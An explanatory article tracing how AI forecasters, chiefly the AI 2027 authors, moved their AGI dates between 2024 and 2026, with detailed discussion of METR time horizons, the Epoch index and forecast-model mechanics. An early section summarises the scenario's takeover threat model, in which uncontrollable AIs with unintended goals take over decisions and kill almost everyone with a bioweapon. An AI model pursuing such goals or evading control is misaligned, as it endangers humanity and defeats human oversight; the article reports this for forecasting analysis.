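# How forecasters of near-term superintelligence revised their dates from 2024 to 2026, and what happened to their warnings of catastrophe

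## The forecasts of 2024 and the measurements that tested them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of it. Until a few years ago, forecasts of either often fell around the middle of the century. In 2021 the forecaster Eli Lifland still gave a date of roughly 2060. In 2024 several prominent people in and around the leading AI companies gave much earlier dates, most of them before 2030. Many also warned that such systems might escape human control and kill or permanently sideline humanity. Many of these forecasters have since changed their dates, in 2025 mostly to later ones and in 2026 mostly to earlier ones.

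| Person | Milestone | Date given in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher | AGI | 2027, at even odds |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | AGI | 2027, "strikingly plausible" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | As early as 2026 |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" from September 2024 |

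Aschenbrenner gave his date in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Amodei in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Altman in *The Intelligence Age*, and Musk in posts and interviews that spring. These dates are different kinds of claim. Kokotajlo's is the midpoint of a range, Amodei's is an earliest date, and Altman's phrase applies only from 2030, since two thousand days from September 2024 end in March of that year. Not everyone in these circles agreed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a record kept by the forecasting group Kokotajlo leads, gives Lifland's date as 2038 in January 2024 and 2032 by December, while he and Kokotajlo were drafting the same scenario.

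### The argument, and where dates come into it

That scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and lays out the common argument in more detail than most. Lifland goes through it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The argument has five steps.

1. **Inputs grow.** Companies buy more chips, hire more researchers and find better algorithms, and models improve as a result. A date comes in here, as a rate of growth.
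2. **AI automates AI research.** Coding goes first and the rest of the research job follows. This is the step that most forecast dates refer to.
3. **Takeoff follows.** Better AI does faster research, which produces better AI. In *AI 2027* the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence lasts about a year. That is a duration, and it could begin in 2027 or in 2045.
4. **Nobody can reliably align or control the resulting systems.** Their goals differ from those their developers intended, and the developers can't keep them in check. No date.
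5. **Humans lose control.** In the scenario's darker ending, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions until their approval is a formality, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. The year belongs to the story. The step itself needs none.

A forecaster who learns that step 2 will come three years late learns nothing directly about steps 4 and 5. But the steps aren't fully independent, because faster progress leaves less time for safety work before control matters. In the scenario's better ending, the leading company has a few months to spare, switches to a safer way of building AI, and gets lucky. Lifland says the authors tried to write an ending with a longer, more robust slowdown but couldn't make the geopolitics believable. A later date might therefore lower the risk if people use the extra years for safety work.

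### What a date in a forecast means

Few serious forecasters believe in a single year. They spread their belief over many years, in a probability distribution, and then somebody quotes one number from it. Which number matters a good deal. Take an invented forecaster writing at the start of 2025:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031–2040 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
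| Chance that AGI arrives then | 2% | 8% | 16% | 11% | 8% | 7% | 28% | 20% |
| Chance that it has arrived by the end | 2% | 10% | 26% | 37% | 45% | 52% | 80% | – |

The modal year, the most likely one, is 2027. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2030. The median is later because AGI could arrive very late but can't arrive before the present, which skews the distribution. This forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year while giving 84% odds against it. If bad news for AI progress shifted five percentage points of probability from 2028 to the far future, the median would move past 2030 and the mode would stay at 2027.

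Lifland says 2027 was close to the modal year for all of the scenario's authors, while Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 when they published. The following winter, several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, compared the old mode with newer medians or model outputs and reported the difference as a change of mind. The AI Futures Project objected that this overstated the shift, but conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. A forecasting model run with every input at its median can also give a date noticeably different from the median of its full distribution.

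### METR's time horizon

Forecasters argued most over a measurement from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed ranking models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a skilled human needs to do them.

The human side comes first. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. Where METR has no reliable human time, it mostly falls back on an expert's estimate. Then an AI agent with access to tools tries each task several times, and METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. For each model METR fits a curve, which in simplified form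 is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied the figures from METR's data file in October 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% and only about 70 minutes for 80%. Those two numbers imply a β of roughly 0.6, which is a very shallow curve. The model's predicted success rate drops only from about four in five on one-hour tasks to one in two on twelve-hour tasks.

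A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work unattended, as people often assume. METR (2026) published a note in January by one of the original paper's main authors to correct this and other misreadings. Agents usually finish tasks of that difficulty several times faster than people do. The horizon doesn't describe a professional's working day either, because the people hired to do the tasks started each one without prior context, as a new freelancer would, and the tasks are neatly defined, with success criteria that a program can check. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also cautions that a 50% success rate doesn't mean an even chance on every task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and was erratic on the rest.

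| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
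| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to the tracker in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The first four rows come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-measured 14 models. The Opus rows include a later correction. In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. To reach month-long tasks, about 167 working hours, it would have to double five more times from Opus 4.5's level. That would take until August 2028 at 196 days per doubling, or until February 2027 at 89 days. Much of the disagreement about dates is over which of these rates will continue, or whether growth will keep accelerating.

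### How far to trust the curve

In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its own fitting procedure. A penalty on steep curves had flattened all of them slightly, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent estimates by up to 20% and changed older ones less. In a post on the mistake, METR (2026) looked for other weak points and concluded that the statistics mattered less than the choice of tasks, which alone can often change a horizon estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

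The estimates are least reliable at the longest horizons. The suite has around 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and of the 31 that take eight hours or more, humans had completed only five under timed conditions. By February 2026 METR (2026) was already calling the suite nearly saturated. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, too few failures remain to show where its success rate drops to half, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this is strictly better performance, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now be steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks brought the estimate down to about 7 hours. This is why METR labels anything above 16 hours unreliable, and why the entry for Mythos Preview is best read as beyond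 the range the suite can measure.

Outside statisticians have found the trend more reliable than the estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift a given model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with human time and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the growth after GPT-4 required less improvement than it appeared to. The growth since early 2025 has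 all been above 30 minutes, so it deserves more weight.

It is harder to tell whether these results carry over to ordinary work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new suite of longer, more open-ended tasks that METR released in November 2026. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In the same update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

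Figures from inside the companies are lower still. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, so they succeeded about half the time on tasks of a few hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks (the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time) at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 at Google, and says that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times higher. The gap is large, but his claim that it is widening is less secure, because OpenAI's staff may give their agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

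### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Instead of timing tasks, the research institute Epoch AI pools many tests in its Capabilities Index. A statistical model assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI system an ability, which puts systems that never took the same tests on one scale. Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian outlet iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

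Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, close to METR's post-2023 figure. The rule was derived from models that METR had measured, so this agreement provides less support than independent data would. Epoch has also found that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can train models against those checks.

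The index became central to the debate in November 2026 through Anthropic's in-house version. After four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, METR reported on 5 November that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but called that share very uncertain.

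The caveats are serious. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's own plausible range for the overall speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3 times, the index may overstate real improvement because it favours easily checked tasks, and the earlier years may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also blacked out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Naam adds that part of the company's gain was catching up with rivals, and he points to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. Outsiders can't settle that dispute because the key data is hidden.

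### Whether AI makes programmers faster

METR also tested whether AI tools made developers faster. In a trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 real tasks in code they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer with AI, which is a coding uplift of about 0.84x, where 2x means twice as fast. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and they still believed afterwards that it had.

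METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and in February 2026 it estimated the uplift at between 1.04x and 1.2x. It thought the true uplift was probably higher, because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, and their refusals removed from the experiment some of the tasks where AI helps most.

Neither result measures how fast a whole laboratory makes progress, but the first trial is a reason to be cautious about self-reports. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff with access to its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

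### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 and said that a slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had helped shape his intuitions. The developer trial followed in July. In August METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread on the result, one commenter noted that a curve published with *AI 2027* called for four hours at 80% by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would get there. No model did, and Opus 4.5, released in November, reached about 49 minutes.

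Yet progress in 2025 was faster than the historical trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put that year's doubling time for the horizon at about 135 days, against 210 historically. But he had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon would reach eight hours by that summer, and GPT-5 fell short of that, so the evidence supported later dates even though progress had sped up.

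The measurements began to point toward faster progress in January 2026. METR's larger set of tasks raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, so part of the August disappointment had come from the old set. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and its horizon was 12 hours even after the March correction. Naam's version of the METR chart shows Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of four hours at 80% success in early 2026, a few months later than the *AI 2027* curve had projected for that level.

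The Anthropic report came next. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls it the most influential new evidence behind that month's alarmed statements and shortened forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with shortening the forecasts but was impatient with how long it had taken. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and that people who waited for METR to confirm it should have moved their dates long before.

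## AI 2027: how the authors' dates moved

The *AI 2027* forecasters spent most of 2025 moving their dates later, then moved them earlier five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote it with Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student specialising in AI hardware; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

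Kokotajlo was already known for AI forecasting. In 2021 he published a scenario for the next five years in which he correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that didn't arrive.

In *AI 2027*, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and AI passes human level around the middle of that year. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, puts superintelligence in early 2028, while a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *AI 2027* puts it at the end of 2027.

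### Why the story takes place in 2027

When the team started work in the summer of 2024, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, was 2027. By publication it was 2028. The team kept 2027 in the story because it was still the single year he thought most likely and, as Alexander admitted, "because it would be annoying to change". Other team members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team saw about an 80% chance of slower progress.

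Lifland's own forecasts were years later than the dates in his scenario. His median was 2031 for AGI and 2030 for the superhuman coder, the coding milestone that the authors used at the time. AI 2027 reaches full coding automation around the start of 2027.

The way the authors wrote the story also favoured an early date. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. Suppose a forecast has four stages, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking two years. If a writer picks the likelier length for every stage, the story will span two years, but the chance that all four stages go that quickly is only about 13%. A story can therefore move faster than its authors expect even when each step is the most likely one.

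### The record

In January 2026 AI Futures Project published a history of both men's AGI medians, and it has updated its forecasts three times since. By AGI the group means "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 entries below are calculated from the group's statement that both medians had moved about 1.5 years earlier.

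**Daniel Kokotajlo**

| When | AGI median | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | None on record; inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | None on record; inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None on record |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None on record |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | None on record for the move; he had just joined OpenAI |
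| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work; slower gains from pretraining |
| April 2025 | 2028 | No change |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose analysis he broadly accepted |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress "somewhat slower" than in the scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None on record; the group had just released a new forecasting model |
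| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Three ways of dating automated coding agreed |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all the authors | METR's report on Anthropic |

**Eli Lifland**

| When | AGI median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | He discounted early dates because the field attracts people who believe in them |
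| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He forgets exactly; probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly, time spent around people with earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the group's first model; high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The first model's two versions gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder |
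| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to that model; "downlift", or AI tools slowing developers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The finished model, adjusted by his own judgement |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Better evidence, with less allowance for unknown errors in the model |
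| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all the authors | METR's report on Anthropic |

The forecasts moved much less in 2025 than they had in earlier years. Kokotajlo moved his forecast about four decades earlier between 2018 and 2022, and Lifland moved his almost three decades earlier between 2021 and the scenario's publication. Lifland's forecast reached its latest date of this episode in November 2025, when it returned to where it had been in mid-2024.

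Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts aren't independent. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic had convinced him, and he and Lifland later worked from the same forecasting model. Shifts they make together are therefore weaker evidence than two strangers reaching the same conclusion. Lifland also acknowledges that the people around him influenced him somewhat in 2024, which is probably true of many forecasters, though few write it down.

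Some of Kokotajlo's older entries come from statements about related milestones, so his 2027 dates don't all refer to the same event. In November 2020 he was forecasting the "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome. By November 2023 his forecast was for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

### The headlines of January 2026

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a model of AI progress that put full coding automation about three to five years later than the project's previous model did. The next month, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Irish Examiner* used the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" and reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". *The Independent*, the *Daily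 Mirror*, *The Washington Post* and *Inc.* published similar stories.

AI Futures Project replied the same month with a list of errors. It accused *The Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Mirror* of implying that the authors had been confident about 2027. The least accurate headline was in *Inc.*, which reported that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. In the scenario, that happens only in the darker ending, and not until 2030.

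Another complaint was that four of the papers had compared the old modal year with the new model's output. The *Post* had also compared that year with medians Kokotajlo gave in a tweet. The medians were already later than the mode when the scenario came out, so part of the reported change did not come from anyone changing their mind.

The same four papers had also mistaken Lifland's view for Kokotajlo's. The model's public website lets visitors enter their own assumptions, and at the time it opened with Lifland's, as a note at the top left of the page explained. Lifland has consistently given later dates than Kokotajlo, so treating the opening page as Kokotajlo's view made him look much less worried about the near term than he was. Even Lifland thought the page's AGI date was too late. He considered the model's takeoff too slow and set his own median 1.5 years earlier.

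Kokotajlo's median moved from mid-2028 to December 2030 in nine months, a delay of about two and a half years. Lifland's moved from mid-2031 to January 2035, a delay of three and a half years. These figures follow the group's own chart, which treats a bare year as the middle of that year. Measuring from the scenario's 2027 to Kokotajlo's new median gives three and a half years, which overstates his revision by a year. Measuring from 2027 to Lifland's new median gives seven and a half years, three times Kokotajlo's revision.

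The reporters had some justification, though, because the group had named its scenario after 2027 and the old medians were hard to find. Alexander gave Kokotajlo's median of 2028 in the launch post, but only near the end. The scenario's front page did not say that the medians were later than 2027 until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The figure of three to five years came from the group's own announcement, and only readers who knew that Lifland never fully believed the old model could tell that his opinion had moved less than the model's output. AI Futures Project conceded that its old medians had been easy to miss and changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

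The newspapers were right that both men had moved their dates later. This was true on every like-for-like comparison, and Kokotajlo had said publicly in November that things were going more slowly than in the scenario. But the headlines linked the delay to the destruction of humanity, whereas the new model gave a later date for automated coding.

### April and August 2026

The stories appeared when Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates were at or near their latest since the scenario came out. On 2 April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier again. The coding milestone was now the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

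Most of the group's stated reasons were based on METR's work. The group switched to METR's larger set of tasks, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and decided that time horizons were growing faster than it had thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed a doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed four months, and Lifland four and a half. The group also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. It gave a little weight to company researchers who expected automated AI research even sooner than the group did.

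Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how good an AI must be to replace programmers, as well as revising his view of how fast AI was improving. This change was more a matter of judgement. He had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut this to one year. If time horizons double steadily every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date about six months closer, perhaps a third of his total move.

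On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Until then, they had used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Now they also tried coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, and all three approaches gave similar answers.

The forecasters used the model's results differently. Kokotajlo moved its date for the Automated Coder one month earlier because real progress seemed to be about three quarters as fast as in the scenario. Lifland allowed extra time for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when he forecast a superhuman coder in 2030 and the model's date was December 2028. By August 2026 he thought his date had been better than the model's. Brendan Halstead, publishing his first forecast with the group,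 gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He considered the model's figures of 70% and nearly 90% too confident.

In October Kokotajlo told an interviewer that there was about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029, as the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*.

### Changes in what the dates refer to

After April 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder milestone in its coding forecasts with the Automated Coder. It described the superhuman coder as "similar but somewhat stronger" than the new milestone. Lifland's median moved from 2030 for the superhuman coder to early 2032 for the Automated Coder, apparently a slip of about a year and a half. A weaker milestone should arrive sooner, so the slip would have been longer had he kept the original one.

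In November 2026 the group changed its headline milestone again, to the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The AI has to do all the coding and also choose what to study, design the experiments and interpret the results.

| Forecast from | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
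|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In this case, the change of milestone makes Kokotajlo's shift to an earlier date look smaller than it was. In April he expected AI to take over coding in mid-2028. By November he expected it to take over coding and the rest of the research job in 2027.

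Starting with the August update, the forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but AI Futures Project admitted that its forecasters hadn't thought much about it and that some had been assuming no slowdown. It is therefore unclear exactly what the older dates were forecasts of. Removing the possibility of a slowdown can only make a date earlier, so the new condition may explain some of August's small shift, but the group didn't estimate how much.

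This matters more as a slowdown becomes more likely. By November Amodei had called on all the leading laboratories to slow down together, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had supported him, according to The Indian Express. If they do slow down and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecast won't have failed, because it was conditional on there being no slowdown.

### November 2026

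In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that all six of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. Their probabilities of TED-AI arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They said they had many reasons, the biggest of which was METR's report.

The group inferred from METR's figures for Anthropic that AI alone was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. According to a Chinese account of the update, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the scenario reaches the same speed only around April 2027, so the group says reality is five months ahead of the story. This doesn't directly conflict with the August estimate that progress was at three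 quarters of the scenario's pace, because that estimate averaged several kinds of progress and the November comparison uses only one.

There is little public evidence for the new dates because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A published curve supports the estimate that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, although 凤凰网 notes that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR credited about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and the 1.7 depends on that share, but much less is public about it. Mother Jones reported that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is herself alarmed, said publicly that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

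The group's methods also give dates more than a year apart. Its full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's employees report gives mid-2028. The authors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

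Mowshowitz thought the revision went in the right direction but too far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that people were starting to treat full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He wrote that he would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed development and nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

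## AI 2027: why the calculations gave new dates

*AI 2027* took its dates from a computer simulation, and the authors had to estimate most of its inputs themselves. Between May 2025 and August 2026 they corrected the simulation, replaced it, and then changed the replacement's inputs. The dates moved each time, partly because of new measurements of AI, and partly because of mistakes found in the calculation and changes of opinion about how capable an AI must be before it can replace programmers.

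### Extending the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published the first version of *Timelines Forecast* alongside the scenario. Nikola Jurkovic was then at Harvard and interning part-time at METR. They forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. Their definition requires that a company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

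The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizon in five steps.

1. **Start from the best public model.** In March 2025 that was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.
2. **Choose the horizon that counts as a superhuman coder.** Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work. Lifland thought six months of real company work would do, but he raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and its human testers were new to the code.
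3. **Choose a growth rate.** Both men assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. METR's data gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and three and a half since 2024.
4. **Adjust for cost and secrecy.** They added about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release.
5. **Let AI speed up its own development.** Better algorithms supplied half of AI progress in 2024, on their assumption, and more computing power the other half. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic 5.5 times. The simulation phased this speed-up in gradually, so AI was already accelerating research before it could do all the coding.

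Most inputs were ranges, such as Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon, which ran from one month to 1,200 years. The simulation drew a value from each range, calculated a date, and repeated this thousands of times. Lifland's median date was August 2027, and Jurkovic's was also in 2027.

### Why the shape of the curve matters

A constant doubling time gives exponential growth. The authors thought growth might be superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the last, and they modelled this by making every doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

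T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 10T. With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows the formula's results for different requirements, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes and leaving out steps 4 and 5.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Each doubling 10% quicker | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% slower |
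|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 2.4 years | 3.7 years | 5.9 years |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 3.1 years | 6.1 years | 14 years |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 3.4 years | 8.7 years | 30 years |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's estimates of the required horizon differed by a factor of more than 80. That difference moves the forecast date by almost two and a half years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. On that curve, raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200 years adds only another four months.

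Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. Lifland told AXRP that he had thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he wasn't sure the data supported it and many people disagreed, so he gave exponential and superexponential growth equal weight. With everything else at Lifland's best guess, his weights put the median on the exponential curve, at 6.1 years. Moving six percentage points from the exponential to the superexponential curve would bring it down to 3.1 years. The full simulation varies the other inputs too, so its median wouldn't jump like that, but it still depended a lot on a hunch about the shape of the curve.

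One argument for superexponential growth is that AI needs fewer new skills to move to longer tasks as its time horizon grows. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require learning many unrelated things, but an AI that can carry out a hundred-year project already knows how to plan, notice mistakes and change course, so it needs to learn little more for a five-hundred-year one. Lifland also argues that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so on this argument growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

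A physicist commenting on a later model from the AI Futures Project objected that any machine is finite, and that chess programs have far surpassed humans without being able to solve infinitely long puzzles. He expected exponential growth to continue, but thought that AI might already match a superhuman coder at an 80% horizon of about one month. Kokotajlo replied that this was a reasonable view, and that visitors to the group's website could set up the model that way. That view doesn't necessarily lead to a late date. In the table, meeting Jurkovic's low requirement with a constant doubling time takes only about seven months longer than meeting Lifland's high requirement with superexponential growth.

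### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second method, which first estimates when AI will score about as well on METR's RE-Bench as the best human could in eight hours. The authors fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and got a date sometime in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at 2024's pace of progress.

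| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a human about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests to check the result | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the authors had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
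| Simple total, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

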